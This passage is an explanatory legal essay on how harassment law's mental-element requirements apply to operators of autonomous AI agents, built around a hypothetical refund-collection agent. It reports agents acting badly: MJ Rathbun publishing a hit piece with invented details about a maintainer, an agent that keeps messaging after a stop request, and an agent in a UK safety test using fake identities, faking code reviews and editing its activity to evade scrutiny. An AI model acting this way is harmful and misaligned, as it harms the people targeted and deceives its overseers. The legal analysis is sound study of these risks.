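# Intent requirements in harassment law and AI agents that act without human direction

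## Why harassment law asks what someone intended

In law, harassment is a pattern of unwanted behaviour towards a particular person that causes alarm or distress. Stalking is closely related and typically involves following, watching or repeatedly contacting someone. In *Hayes v Willoughby* (2013), the UK Supreme Court described harassment as a persistent and deliberate course of unreasonable, oppressive conduct that targets another person and is "calculated to" cause alarm, fear or distress, and does cause it.

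Harassment and stalking offences usually refer to a person's state of mind, with words such as "deliberate" or "calculated". When a person types and sends sixty messages, there is seldom any doubt that they knew what they were doing. With AI agents, the connection between the messages and a person's state of mind is less certain. An AI agent is software built on an AI model that chooses and carries out its own steps towards a goal, such as sending messages or publishing posts. Its messages can form a pattern that would count as harassment if a person had sent them, even though no person planned the pattern or knew of it. Whether the law can still apply to the people behind the agent depends first on what an offence consists of.

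### Conduct and the mental element

A criminal offence normally requires both conduct and a mental element. The mental element, or mens rea, is the state of mind the offender must have while carrying out the conduct.

The *Model Penal Code* gives the clearest account of the act and the mental element. The American Law Institute, a body of judges, practitioners and scholars, wrote it as a template for state legislatures. The Code defines an act as a "bodily movement". A person can be liable for failing to act only if the definition of the offence expressly covers the failure or the law separately imposes a duty to act. The mental element applies to each part of an offence, so one offence can combine several states of mind. For example, a person may intend to dial a number but be merely careless about how the call affects whoever picks up.

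The Code replaces the many older terms for guilty states of mind with four ranked levels, with strict liability below them. Suppose a man keeps telephoning a former business partner. If he calls at three every morning to frighten her, he acts with purpose, because her fear is his conscious object. If he only wants his tools back, but she has told him that every call makes her ill, he acts with knowledge when he calls again, because he is aware that the call is practically certain to distress her.

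He is reckless if she has never picked up, a mutual friend has warned him that the calls may be upsetting her, and he thinks "perhaps they are" and keeps calling. He has consciously disregarded a substantial and unjustifiable risk, and the Code also requires that doing so be a gross departure from how a law-abiding person would behave. He is negligent if he calls forty times in one evening without ever considering that the calls might upset her, although a reasonable person would have seen the risk. The Code requires a gross departure from reasonable care here too, so ordinary carelessness is not enough.

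Strict liability, which the Code calls "absolute" liability, requires no state of mind. If a rule fined any company that called a number on a no-call register, for example, a company that dialed such a number from an out-of-date list would break it even if every employee had taken care.

The largest difference between these mental states is arguably the one between recklessness and negligence, because only the reckless caller has noticed the risk. Courts also draw a line between knowledge and recklessness. ALI's *U.S. Supreme Court Cites Model Penal Code* (2021) summarises *Borden v. United States*, a sentencing case in which Justice Elena Kagan, writing for a plurality, grouped recklessness with negligence as less blameworthy than purpose or knowledge. Kagan reasoned that recklessness and negligence both involve too little concern about a risk of injury, whereas purpose and knowledge involve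 a deliberate choice to do harm with full awareness.

Several other rules in the Code matter for people who act through a machine. If the definition of an offence does not specify a mental element, recklessness is enough. A person who is aware of a high probability that a fact exists counts as knowing it, unless they actually believe it does not exist. A conditional purpose ordinarily still counts as a purpose, so a creditor who means to frighten a debtor only if the debtor does not pay still has the purpose of frightening. Purpose also differs from motive. The creditor's motive is to get money, but the creditor may still have the purpose of causing fear as a means of getting it.

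English law adds an "ought to know" standard, which resembles negligence. A person meets it if a reasonable person with the same information would have realised that the conduct was harassment.

### When each act is lawful alone

With most offences, such as punching someone, a single act already looks wrong to an onlooker. LibreTexts' *Stalking*, a chapter in an American textbook, contrasts assault with stalking, whose individual acts may look merely annoying, or even harmless, until someone views them in context. Legislators were slow to treat such patterns as crimes. For many years in Canada, a person could persistently follow someone and make them fear for their safety without committing a crime, so long as the follower made no contact, according to the Department of Justice Canada's *A Handbook for Police and Crown Prosecutors on Criminal Harassment*.

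Modern statutes address this with the concept of a course of conduct, a pattern of usually two or more acts. The leading English authority is *Iqbal v Dean Manson Solicitors*, in which a solicitor sued a former employer over three hostile letters (Craven, 2011, *Case Law Iqbal v Dean Manson Harassment by Letter*). According to 5RB's *Iqbal v Dean Manson Solicitors*, the High Court judge considered each letter separately and found that the first two could not amount to harassment, that the third arguably could, and that one letter is not a course of conduct. The appeal judges rejected that method, holding that the course of conduct as a whole must have the quality of harassment. Lord Justice Rix gave the example of a caller who rings and hangs up without speaking, which may be neutral if it happens once but may well be harassment if it happens many times.

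The acts must also be sufficiently connected in type and context. *Protection from harassment or stalking* (Card and Molloy, 2016) collects cases that show how much their timing can vary. Three telephone calls to a former partner within five minutes were enough for a conviction, although the victim heard all three messages in one sitting. At the other extreme, judges have suggested that a threat once a year, on the victim's birthday, could suffice. The Crown Prosecution Service's *Stalking or Harassment*, the guidance for prosecutors in England and Wales, adds that a common motive may connect the acts, although the prosecution never has to prove motive. It also recognises "harassment by proxy", in which the offender harasses a victim through family members or other people.

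*DPP v Hardy* (2008) is the case in this group that comes closest to one involving an AI agent. Hardy telephoned a small company to ask why his partner had not got a job. When he received no explanation, he set his telephone to redial automatically and made 95 more calls in 90 minutes, remarking that he was "set for the night". The magistrates found no case to answer, but the High Court held that this could be harassment. Although the first call was an ordinary enquiry and the telephone dialled the rest, Hardy knew that it was calling repeatedly.

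Many people make repeated, unwelcome contact for reasons that the law is meant to protect. A salesman, for example, may call back because some customers change their minds. Under the checklist in Kitsap County's *Unlawful Harassment Benchcard*, Washington State judges consider who began the contact, whether the other person gave clear notice that it was unwelcome, and whether the conduct appears designed to alarm, annoy or harass.

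Journalists have more freedom under harassment law. In *Thomas v News Group Newspapers*, which Craven also discusses, a woman said she had received racist hate mail after *The Sun* ran a series of articles about her complaint against police officers. The judges let her claim proceed but held that press articles can amount to harassment only in exceptional circumstances.

A debt collector's case falls between these two. Community Law, a New Zealand legal information service, explains that debt collectors can make contact that would ordinarily count as harassment, since collecting a debt is a lawful purpose, but that they may lose this protection if they go beyond that purpose.

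The law distinguishes such people from harassers largely by their state of mind. In *Com. v. Riggle* (2026), the Pennsylvania Superior Court quoted a state offence that requires both an intent to harass, annoy or alarm and a course of conduct that serves no legitimate purpose. In a Delaware case on FindLaw, a man kept making unwelcome overtures to a woman, and the judges called his state of mind "the critical element".

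A person's state of mind can also change while the conduct stays the same. In *Hayes v Willoughby*, Michael Willoughby was convinced that a businessman he had once worked for was a fraudster, and wrote to public bodies about it for years. The Official Receiver, who investigates failed companies, counted at least 400 communications with Willoughby. English law excuses harassment pursued to prevent or detect crime, and at first Willoughby had reasonable grounds. In June 2007 the Official Receiver reported that the evidence did not support his allegations, but Willoughby carried on. The UK Supreme Court held by four to one that from then on his persistence was irrational and he could no longer claim the purpose of detecting crime. Lord Reed dissented, arguing that a purpose is whatever the person actually has in mind and that Parliament had not required it to be rational.

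English law relies on intent less than American law tends to, and it also requires the conduct to be serious. In *Worthington & Anor v Metropolitan Housing Trust Ltd* (2018), the Court of Appeal repeated an earlier judge's warning that irritation, annoyance and even some upset are part of everyday dealings, and that conduct must be "oppressive and unacceptable" to count as harassment. Even the word "calculated" in the usual definition of harassment may have little to do with intent. One English court took it to require intention or perhaps recklessness, while another took it to mean "likely". Card and Molloy prefer the second reading because the first would conflict with the "ought to know" standard.

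### Who answers, and in which court

In a criminal case, the state prosecutes and the court can punish. In a civil case, the injured person sues, usually for compensation or for an order that the conduct stop. One course of conduct can lead to both. Under the English statute, as the Court of Appeal described it in *Worthington*, the basic offence carried up to six months in prison, and the victim could separately claim damages for anxiety and financial loss.

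Liability is personal when it rests on the defendant's own conduct and state of mind. It is vicarious when one party, typically an employer, is liable for another's wrong. In *Vicarious liability in tort*, Kiefel (2017), then Chief Justice of Australia, called this "something of an anomaly" because A has to pay B for an injury that C caused, although A was not at fault.

### How an AI agent comes to persist

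A chatbot produces text and waits for the next question, whereas an agent keeps working toward a goal. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), people often set this goal in ordinary language, and the agent pursues it with tools such as memory, a web browser and a computer interface. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) includes "little to no human oversight" in its definition of an agent. *ASTELD* (2026), which proposes a way of classifying agents, defines them partly by their ability to act without a person approving each step. The operator is the person or company that starts the agent and gives it its goal and accounts. The developer is whoever built the model or the agent software.

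Persistence follows naturally from this design. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes the basic cycle: the agent gathers context, takes an action and observes the outcome. Suppose the goal is to get an answer from someone who does not reply. The agent sends an email, checks the inbox and finds nothing. In the next cycle it may send a second email, or a text message in case the email address is dead. It may then comment on the person's business page. The agent treats each unanswered message as a failed attempt, and a competent agent tries another way after a failure. Hardy's telephone could only ring the same number again, whereas an agent can reword the message, change the channel or look up a relative.

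A carefully designed agent that received a stop request, a message asking it to cease contact, would end the task or pass the request to its operator. Operators cannot count on agents to do this. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) studied agents that sent email, ran commands and managed files on their own, and judged that these agents could not reliably recognise when to defer to their owner. Unwanted attention from agents has already occurred. In early 2026, an agent named MJ Rathbun published an attack on a software maintainer who had rejected its code.

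AI agents are difficult for criminal law because an agent does what a culpable person would do without being one. *Operational Agency* (2026), a legal paper, argues that this makes the requirement of a guilty mind hard to apply, and that prosecutors may charge the nearest human, regardless of how much control that person had. After an Uber self-driving test car killed someone in 2018, prosecutors found no basis for charging the company and charged the safety driver.

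An AI agent may send messages without anyone directing it. A legal commentary on Mondaq describes a hypothetical hospital whose billing agent, told to maximise receipts and obey the law, starts to submit inflated codes. The fraud offence requires someone to act "knowingly and willfully", and the commentary argues that the humans involved were negligent at worst. The heads of several US federal agencies were more confident in April 2023, when they declared that existing legal authorities apply to AI as they do to other practices. They may well be right about civil law, which often has a less demanding mental element.

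### The refund example

In a hypothetical case, an operator has paid $180 to a sole trader (someone who runs a business alone) and honestly believes the trader owes the money back. The operator tells an AI agent to recover it, gives the agent an email account, a phone number and a social media account, and goes away for five days.

Over those five days the agent sends 64 messages by email, text and public comment. It also contacts the trader's sister. On day two the trader asks for the messages to stop, but the agent continues. It never makes a threat, and most of the messages would each look like an ordinary reminder on its own. By day five the trader is seriously distressed.

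The three versions contain the same messages but differ in who the operator is and what the operator had a chance to know.

- Version A: the operator is an individual who learns nothing of what the agent is doing until day five.
- Version B: the operator is an individual who sees the stop request on day two, could halt the agent, and does nothing.
- Version C: the operator is a company that runs the agent for 10,000 customers, one of whom wants the $180 back. Complaints from people the agent has contacted are piling up in a log.

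## Agents that targeted people without being told to

The best-documented case of an AI agent targeting a particular person, apparently without instructions, is the MJ Rathbun incident of February 2026. Most of the evidence comes from four blog posts by the target, Scott Shambaugh, and from what the agent published.

### The MJ Rathbun incident

Shambaugh is a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a Python charting library with about 130 million downloads a month. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (The Shamblog, 2026), Shambaugh wrote that a surge of poor AI-written contributions was straining the volunteers, so the project required a human who understood the code to take part in every new contribution.

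MJ Rathbun ran on OpenClaw, an open-source agent program that people run on their own computers, according to Krebs on Security (2026). Around 11 February, the agent proposed a change that made one matplotlib operation about a third faster. Shambaugh had written up the task as an exercise for beginners, and he closed the request with a comment that the task was for human contributors.

According to the agent's own account in Rathbun's *Two Hours of War* (2026), it next searched Shambaugh's record on GitHub, the site that hosts the project's code, and found that he had made similar speed improvements himself. It then published a post of about 1,100 words, "Gatekeeping in Open Source: The Scott Shambaugh Story", accusing him of prejudice, insecurity and protecting his "little fiefdom". Shambaugh said the agent had also looked up personal information about him on the wider internet and presented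 invented details as fact in the post.

The agent then commented on the closed request, tagging Shambaugh and linking to the post. The link was wrong, so it deleted the comment and posted it again. It wrote a second public post about him the same day, titled *Two Hours of War*. The next steps listed there included watching whether he "responds or doubles down" and perhaps appealing to the other maintainers.

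Within about two days the agent published an apology, but the accusatory post stayed online and the agent kept offering code to other projects. According to a follow-up post by Shambaugh, reprinted in the AI Incident Database (2026), the matplotlib maintainers later decided that the speed gain was too fragile to be worth having, so they would not have accepted the change from anyone.

### What the operator said

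Six days after the attack, the operator came forward anonymously with a statement that The Shamblog quotes at length. They called the project "a kind of social experiment" to see whether an agent could contribute to scientific software. The agent's main task was to find and fix bugs in science-related projects and submit the fixes. The operator also told it to set its own reminders, check GitHub for mentions of itself, respond to issues, and blog frequently so that the operator could read the blog instead of getting messages.

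The operator supervised the agent minimally. They described sending replies of five to ten words, and when the agent reported a comment on its code, they usually answered with something like "you respond, dont ask me". They denied telling the agent to attack Shambaugh's profile and said they had not read the post before it went up. One line of their statement reads "I did tell it what to say or how to respond", but it comes between two denials and is probably missing a "not". When the agent reported the negative reaction, the operator's whole reply was "you should act more professional". They gave no reason for leaving the agent running for six days after the post.

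The operator also shared the agent's SOUL.md, the file that sets an OpenClaw agent's personality in ordinary English. It began: "You're not a chatbot. You're important. Your a scientific programming God!" It also included the lines "Don't stand down" and "Champion Free Speech". The agent could edit the file itself, and the operator did not know when those two lines had been added or changed. The file's one firm rule was not to be an "asshole" or leak private information, followed by "Everything else is fair game." It contained no instruction to attack anyone and none of the usual tricks for getting past a model's safety training.

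### Whether the agent acted alone

Shambaugh estimated a 75% chance that the agent wrote and published the attack without the operator's instruction, review or approval. He gave a 20% chance that the operator ordered or knowingly allowed it, and a 5% chance that a person was pretending to be an agent.

The activity record supports the view that the agent acted on its own. The Shamblog describes it running continuously for 59 hours, from Tuesday evening to Friday morning, and acting at regular intervals day and night. The attack came eight hours in. The research and the two long posts followed too quickly for a person to have done them by hand, and the posts are polished, while the operator's own statement is rambling and misspelt. Shambaugh also thought a troll was unlikely to apologise and then leave him alone.

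But nobody has verified who the operator is, and they could have invented both the statement and the personality file. They could have messaged the agent at any point during the 59 hours. The operator's six-day wait did not suggest remorse. Someone launched a RATHBUN cryptocurrency within two hours of the story going viral, although Shambaugh suspected opportunists. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) thought an OpenClaw agent might well do this unprompted, but noted that a person could very easily prompt one to do it while keeping full control.

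The activity record is good evidence that software did the writing, but much weaker evidence that nobody asked for it, because a one-line instruction on the operator's own machine would leave no trace on GitHub. The rest of the case for autonomy relies heavily on the word of the operator, who has an obvious interest in playing down their part. Shambaugh's 75% estimate that the agent acted on its own is therefore an informed guess. His 20% estimate that the operator ordered the attack matters more to a prosecutor, who could not prove such an order beyond reasonable doubt on this evidence.

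Within the autonomous scenario, Shambaugh thought the operator may have written a combative personality file and then paid too little attention, or the file may have changed gradually as the agent edited it. He thought the truth was somewhere in between. An operator who wrote "Don't stand down" had more warning that the agent might get into a fight than one whose agent added the line.

### Whether it was harassment

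Suppose the agent did act alone. The incident still has only some of the elements of harassment.

Shambaugh was clearly a specific target. There were probably enough acts for harassment, since the first post, the tagged comment and the second post were all about the same grievance. They came within about two hours, but three telephone calls in five minutes have been enough for a harassment conviction in England. A defence lawyer would reply that this was one publication and a link to it, and that English judges treat press articles as harassment only in exceptional circumstances.

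Distress is harder to establish. Shambaugh wrote that he could "handle a blog post", and because he knew the author was software, he did not fear that an obsessive person might wish him physical harm. Someone who believed a human stranger had written the posts might have been far more frightened. Shambaugh also called terror "the appropriate emotional response", although much of his concern was about what such agents might do to other people. The damage to his reputation was more tangible, since about a quarter of the online comments he saw took the agent's side. The Casualty Actuarial Society's *The STEM Hero at the Front Lines of the AI Revolution* called the episode "agentic cyberbullying" and said that Shambaugh had lost much of his privacy by speaking publicly.

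In Shambaugh's account, no one asked the agent to stop contacting him before the attack. Closing a code request rejects the code but is not a request to stop contact. Shambaugh later asked the operator to shut the agent down, and it was soon inactive on GitHub.

The biggest obstacle is when the operator learned of the attack. If the statement is true, this was only after the first post and the comment were public, and the agent made no further attack in the next six days. That is closer to version A of the refund example, where the operator finds out too late, than to version B, where the operator watches the messages continue. The post did stay online, but leaving it there was a failure to act, which the Model Penal Code treats as criminal only in limited cases.

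### Other unprompted contact

Most of the other reported incidents would not count as a course of conduct, whatever the operator's state of mind, because nobody received more than one message from the same agent.

In *AI Agents Are Now Emailing Me with Their Security Concerns*, the security writer Bruce Schneier (2026) reproduced two unsolicited emails, each from a self-described autonomous agent. One, which signed itself "Tenner", wrote that it had 24 hours to turn $4.75 into $10 and reported which websites had blocked it. The other had surveyed the sign-up forms of nearly 500 online communities for traps aimed at bots. Each agent wrote once, and neither made a threat. Schneier found the emails "vaguely coherent" and seemed more amused than distressed.

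Later that month, Hindustan Times' *ChatGPT allegedly sends email to FBI without user's consent, sparking outrage online* (2026) reported a user's claim that ChatGPT had emailed the FBI from their Gmail account without permission. Even if the claim is accurate, it involved one message to a government agency. Tom's Guide's *AI agents are now emailing researchers on their own* reported that agents have also written to researchers to discuss the agents' own consciousness.

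AI Village is a public experiment in which several agents work towards goals together. In an earlier incident, in December 2025, its agents emailed prominent open-source programmers what Willison called time-wasting "acts of kindness". A single unwanted thank-you note is not a course of conduct, even if many other people receive one. Repeated notes to one programmer could be, but friendly messages would still have to become oppressive to count as harassment.

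A well-known person could eventually receive hundreds of such emails, each from a different agent with a different operator. The effect might resemble harassment, but unless the operators were acting together, each would be responsible for only one message.

An incident at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, involved more persistent contact. AISI's *Incident Report* describes "sustained, unsanctioned action directed at real people and organisations" during a cybersecurity test in July 2026. The institute had given the agents internet access and switched off safety filters. Human Resources Director's *AI agent sent malicious files to real people during safety test* (2026) reports that agents went beyond their task in 10 of 122 runs, taking 19 unsanctioned actions in all.

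In the most serious case, an agent tried to get harmful code into a real open-source project. It researched the maintainers and created several false identities to win their approval. The Decoder's *An AI agent went rogue during UK safety tests* reports that one false account claimed to have checked the code and found it safe, and another thanked the first for its independent review. When someone challenged the agent, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered coming back under a new name, according to Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*. The maintainer refused the code.

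This incident could meet the requirements of repetition and a specific target, since the separate accounts all belonged to one agent. It would probably not meet the distress requirement, because the agent was trying to deceive the maintainer and the technical paper that Willison quotes reported no known real-world harm. Fraud or computer-misuse law fits this conduct better, and also better fits the intrusions into company networks that agents carried out the same summer. AISI knew it had created permissive conditions but had no monitoring designed to watch these tests in real time. It discovered the problem through unusual network traffic.

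None of these incidents matches the refund example, in which an agent sends one person dozens of messages and continues after being asked to stop. Such cases may be rare, or they may go unrecorded because recipients cannot tell an agent from a persistent human or ordinary spam. J. Nathan Matias (2026), who studies online communities, was still asking on 14 November 2026 whether anyone was collecting examples of harassment by AI agents. He linked to one case, Shambaugh's, and expected both directed and unintentional harassment to become more common.

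### Why operators are hard to find

Nobody traced MJ Rathbun to a person. The operator chose to come forward and still did not give a name.

A company that runs a chatbot on its own servers usually has an account record for each user and a log of what the user typed. OpenClaw spreads this information out or removes it. Rathbun's operator ran the agent on a virtual machine, a simulated computer isolated from their own files, and gave it separate accounts. They also switched between models from several providers so that no one company could see everything the agent was doing. Each provider might hold some billing details and a fragment of the text. If an operator uses an open-source model on their own hardware, there may be no outside record of the instructions.

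No single company could have shut the agent down either. Shambaugh pointed out that the large AI companies do not run these agents, and that OpenClaw is free software already on hundreds of thousands of personal computers.

The accounts an agent uses may reveal little about its owner. Tenner, an AI agent, reported that it set up a working email address without a domain name, payment card or phone number, and that mail systems accepted six of its seven messages. Tests meant to keep out bots stopped it repeatedly over twenty hours, but identity checks never did. Tenner was describing its own work, so the report deserves some caution.

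A court could order GitHub or a hosting company to disclose connection and payment records, which might well reveal the operator's name. But the target would first have to work out which companies to ask, and might need several orders in different countries over one abusive post. The agent's own statements are not a reliable alternative. In one comment, MJ Rathbun wrote both that its operator had given it guidance and that it had deployed itself, and Shambaugh advised readers not to give the comment much weight. He has called for rules that would make agents identifiable and tie them to their owners, and that would require platforms to enforce them.

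Someone who learned the operator's name would still have to prove the mental element. The most useful evidence would be the operator's messages to the agent and past versions of its personality file, but both may exist only on the operator's machine. Before the operator came forward, Shambaugh had asked for the file's history. He received only one version, with no record of who had written each line.

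## What state of mind the main statutes require

A harassment or stalking statute can require a state of mind about the contact, its effect, or both. For the contact, it may require that the sender meant to send the messages or at least knew of them. For the effect, it may require that the sender wanted to distress the target, knew the messages would do so, or should have known. In Colorado, for example, a stalker must know about the contact but need not expect it to distress anyone.

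People who deploy AI agents typically intend some contact but no distress. The operator in the refund example wants the agent to contact the trader, and would be content if one polite email secured the $180 refund. If we assume for now that the law treats each of the agent's 64 messages as the operator's own act, the operator's guilt depends largely on whether the statute requires a state of mind about the contact, its effect, or both.

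### Purpose to harass

The most demanding statutes require a wish to harm or upset someone. The US federal stalking offence, section 2261A(2) in the U.S. Code's *Title 18—Crimes and Criminal Procedure*, applies to a person who acts "with the intent to kill, injure, harass, intimidate", or who watches someone for one of those reasons. The person must use the mail, the internet or another channel of interstate commerce to pursue a course of conduct. That conduct must either put the target in reasonable fear of death or serious injury, or cause, attempt to cause or be reasonably expected to cause substantial emotional distress.

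A prosecutor could easily prove distress in the refund example, but intent would be much harder. In version A the operator wanted money and knew nothing about the stream of messages. In version B the operator saw the stop request and let the agent carry on, so they knew the contact was unwelcome. A jury may treat that knowledge as evidence that the operator wanted to upset the trader, but an operator who just didn't bother to stop the agent has a defense. That defense fails if the operator was counting on the pressure. An operator who texts a friend "they'll pay up just to make it stop" has the purpose of causing distress, even if the motive is money.

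Section 2261A does not define "harass", so a prosecutor could go further and argue that continuing to message someone after a stop request is itself harassment. On that reading, anyone who chooses to let the messages continue intends to harass. Proving knowledge would then be enough to prove intent, and the intent requirement would add little.

The Model Penal Code's harassment section, 250.4, also requires a "purpose to harass another". The New Jersey Supreme Court set out the section in *State v. Burkert* (2017). It lists five kinds of conduct:

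- telephone calls made without a purpose of legitimate communication
- insults or taunts likely to provoke violence or disorder
- repeated messages that are anonymous, obscene or abusive in their language, or sent at extremely inconvenient hours
- offensive touching
- "any other course of alarming conduct serving no legitimate purpose of the actor"

The drafters meant the last item mainly for actions, not messages. Their examples were burning a cross on a Black family's lawn, leaving animal carcasses on a neighbour's doorstep and shining a spotlight into a parked car. Courteous reminders about a refund do not fit the list well. But an agent can send messages at any hour, and texts that arrived at three in the morning could satisfy the item on inconvenient hours. The prosecutor would still have to prove the purpose to harass.

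New Jersey modelled its offence on section 250.4 but extended it to repeated acts meant to "alarm or seriously annoy". Burkert, a jail officer angry about insults that a colleague's wife had posted online, wrote lewd captions on the couple's wedding photograph and turned it into flyers. Two lower courts convicted him. The state's Supreme Court accepted that he meant to annoy his colleague but held that this was not a crime. It confined the provision to repeated communications that reasonably make a person fear for their safety or security, or that intolerably invade their privacy. Even an operator who admitted wanting to annoy the trader might therefore escape conviction in New Jersey.

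New York's lesser harassment offence requires intent "to harass, annoy or alarm", according to the New York State Senate's *Harassment in the second degree*. If the charge rests on a course of conduct, the acts must also serve no legitimate purpose.

A Canadian case shows how much a purpose requirement can protect someone with a genuine request. Section 372(3) of Canada's Criminal Code makes it a crime to repeatedly communicate with someone by telecommunication, or cause others to do so, with intent to harass. The law firm Wyman & Williamson describes defending a man who admitted making several calls on several days. The prosecutor argued that he had been reckless, but the judge accepted his testimony that he had no intent to harass. The firm stresses that section 372(3) specifically requires this intent. The account comes from the winning side, but the reasoning follows the statute's words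 and would apply equally to an operator who wanted only a refund.

### Deliberate contact without a wish to distress

Other legislatures have dropped the requirement that the offender want to cause harm. A New York case shows the reason most clearly. On Valentine's Day 2000, a man gave flowers to a 22-year-old student, who later told him that she wanted no further contact. He followed her almost daily for five weeks, and she went to the police five times. On appeal, he argued that the stalking statute was too vague, partly because it did not require intent to cause fear or harm.

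Judge Rosenblatt rejected the argument for New York's highest court in *People v. Stuart* (2003). Many stalkers are delusional and believe that their victims love them or will come to love them. If the law required intent to frighten, they could lawfully continue for as long as they held that belief. The legislature had therefore focused on "what the offenders do, not what they mean by it".

Section 120.45 of the Penal Law covers a person who "intentionally, and for no legitimate purpose" pursues a course of conduct directed at a specific person. The offender must also know, or "reasonably should know", that the conduct is likely to cause reasonable fear for someone's health, safety or property, or that it causes material harm to mental or emotional health. The version concerning material harm applies only if someone has already clearly told the offender to stop. WomensLaw's *Sec. 120.45.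 Stalking in the fourth degree*, updated in September 2025, still has these requirements.

In New York, an AI agent's operator cannot defeat the intent element by pointing to a harmless goal, just as a stalker cannot by pointing to romantic hopes. But Rosenblatt also wrote that nobody can commit the offence "by accident, inadvertence or chance encounter". The operator in version A, who meant the agent to ask for a refund and did not know it was pursuing anyone, would say the 64 messages were that kind of accident. The emotional-harm offence also fails in version A unless the trader's request to the agent counts as telling the operator. In version B the operator knows about the request, and the main remaining dispute is whether the refund claim is a legitimate purpose.

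Colorado's wording is harsher. *C.R.S. Section 18-3-602*, current through fall 2025, applies to a person who "knowingly" and repeatedly contacts another in a way that "would cause a reasonable person to suffer serious emotional distress" and does cause it. "Repeatedly" means on more than one occasion. Contact with a sibling counts too, so the message to the trader's sister is part of the pattern. The section doesn't require a threat or exempt contact that has a legitimate purpose. SPARC (2022), a US resource centre on stalking, notes that the victim need not have told the offender to stop.

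"Knowingly" applies to the contact, not its effect. In *The People of the State of Colorado v. David Samuel Crawford* (2025), Justice Hart held for a unanimous state supreme court that a charge based on repeated contact, rather than on what the messages said, does not require even recklessness about distress. The prosecution therefore has a strong case in Version B, where the operator knew the agent was still contacting the trader and the distress was real.

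Colorado's statute may even cover version A. Someone who gives an agent an email account, a phone number and a social media account probably expects it to send more than one message, and two on separate occasions are enough. Arguably, then, the operator knowingly made repeated contact, and it doesn't matter that they didn't know how bad it became, because the statute requires no mental state for the effect. The defence would reply that expecting two or three reminders is different from knowing about 64, and that the operator must know about the contacts that caused the distress. The defence's argument seems stronger, since two or three reminders would not seriously distress a reasonable person, but the statute's wording does not settle the point.

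The section also covers a person who acts "indirectly through another person", which SPARC reads as covering someone who gets a third party to do the stalking. The phrase does not obviously cover software, since an AI agent is not a person in ordinary usage, and courts traditionally resolve doubts about a criminal statute in the defendant's favour. A prosecutor would do better to argue that the operator contacted the trader directly and used the agent to do it.

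North Dakota goes further than New York in one respect. Its stalking section punishes an intentional course of conduct that frightens, intimidates or harasses someone and serves no legitimate purpose. The section is reprinted in the North Dakota Legislative Assembly's *House Bill No. 1429* (2025), which also extended the offence to robots. It is no defence that the defendant did not intend to frighten anyone, or that nobody had told the defendant to stop. If the defendant did have actual notice, any further attempt at contact is prima facie evidence of intent to stalk, which is enough to prove intent unless other evidence outweighs it. The operator in version B had that notice from day two.

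The European Union also uses intentional conduct as its standard, but for a narrow set of acts. Directive 2024/1385, on violence against women and domestic violence, requires member states to criminalise cyber stalking and cyber harassment by 14 June 2027. Cyber stalking means repeatedly or continuously monitoring someone's movements and activities by electronic means, without consent or legal authority, where this is likely to cause serious harm. The main form of cyber harassment is repeatedly or continuously threatening someone in a way that is likely to make them seriously afraid. Other forms include joining a public online attack on someone and publishing their personal data to incite others to harm them. The refund agent made no threats and tracked nobody, so the directive does not require any country to punish its operator, even in version B, though national laws may go further.

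### Knowledge or recklessness about the effect

Canada's main harassment offence has long required a particular state of mind about whether the target is harassed. Section 264 of the Criminal Code, as quoted in the Department of Justice Canada's handbook for prosecutors, applied to a person who knew that someone was harassed or acted "recklessly as to whether the other person is harassed". The forbidden conduct included communicating repeatedly, "either directly or indirectly", with the target or anyone the target knew, according to JIBC's *Section 264*, a guide for police in British Columbia. The conduct also had to make the target reasonably fear for their own safety or someone else's.

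Under that wording, the operator in version A is not guilty, because they never considered that the agent might harass anyone and so were not reckless. The operator in version B is at least reckless, because they knew from the stop request that the messages were unwelcome and let the agent continue. The prosecution would probably still fail, because polite reminders about $180 are unlikely to make anyone fear for their safety, and the trader's serious distress would not be enough.

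Parliament has since changed the offence. According to the Department of Justice Canada's *Protecting Victims Act* (2026), Bill C-16 became law on 18 June 2026, and most of its reforms were due to take effect on 18 July. A speaker in committee proceedings on openparliament.ca said the bill had "shifted the test towards an objective standard rather than a subjective standard" for criminal harassment. The speaker cited how difficult the process can be for victims, which suggests that the change mainly concerns proof of the victim's fear. If so, it would help a target who cannot show that they were personally afraid, but it would not make the operator in version A any more culpable. The older wording still governs messages sent before the change took effect.

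Section 474.17 of Australia's federal Criminal Code makes it an offence to use a carriage service, such as the telephone network or the internet, in a way that reasonable people would regard as menacing, harassing or offensive in all the circumstances. A single use can be enough. The section does not state a mental element for the harassing quality of the use, so recklessness applies under the Code's general rules. The operator in version A is again unaware of the risk and so not guilty. The operator in version B is in real danger of conviction, because the prosecutor would not need to prove fear or actual distress. That operator's best argument would be that reasonable people would find the messages merely irritating.

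### The "ought to know" standard

The best-known statute that does not require the offender to be aware of doing anything wrong is the Protection from Harassment Act 1997, which applies in England and Wales. Section 1(1) forbids a course of conduct that amounts to harassment and that the person "knows or ought to know amounts to harassment of the other". Section 2 makes a breach a crime. Under section 7, harassment includes causing alarm or distress, and a course of conduct against one person requires conduct on at least two occasions. *Kosar v Bank of Scotland Plc (t/a Halifax)* (2011) established that the defendant can be a company, although the victim must be an individual.

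The test in section 1(2) is objective, but it asks what a reasonable person would think if they had the same information as the defendant. This works for an obsessive who has all the facts and misjudges them, but it works badly for version A, where the operator lacked the facts. The operator knew only that they had asked an agent to recover $180 and left it alone. A reasonable person who knew only this might think that the agent could become a nuisance, but would not conclude that it was harassing anyone.

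A prosecutor has two ways to broaden what counts as the operator's information. If the agent came with a warning that it might contact people persistently, or had done so before, that counts. But this would show only a risk of harassment, and section 1(2) refers to conduct that actually amounts to it. The prosecutor could also argue that the operator possessed everything in the agent's sent folder, because they could have opened it at any time. That stretches the statute's wording, which more naturally describes what a person knows than what they could find out. If courts accepted this argument, the "ought to know" standard would become a duty to supervise.

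In version B the operator has seen the stop request and knows that the agent is still running. If the request read "this is the twentieth message since yesterday, please leave me alone", the pattern would be obvious. If it read only "please stop", the operator might claim to have imagined one or two reminders, but leaving the agent on for three more days without checking would make that claim hard to believe. A conviction is therefore likely if the court finds the messages oppressive enough to count as harassment.

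Singapore's offence of unlawful stalking, in section 7 of the Protection from Harassment Act 2014, has a similar mental element. The defendant must intend to cause harassment, alarm or distress, or know or "ought reasonably to know" that the conduct is likely to cause it. The words "is likely to" could make Singapore slightly stricter than England for an operator who had warning of what the agent might do, because it is easier to foresee that conduct is likely to have an effect than to recognise that it actually has that effect. The operator in version A, who had no warning, would still have a good defence.

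### Continuity of purpose and a specific target

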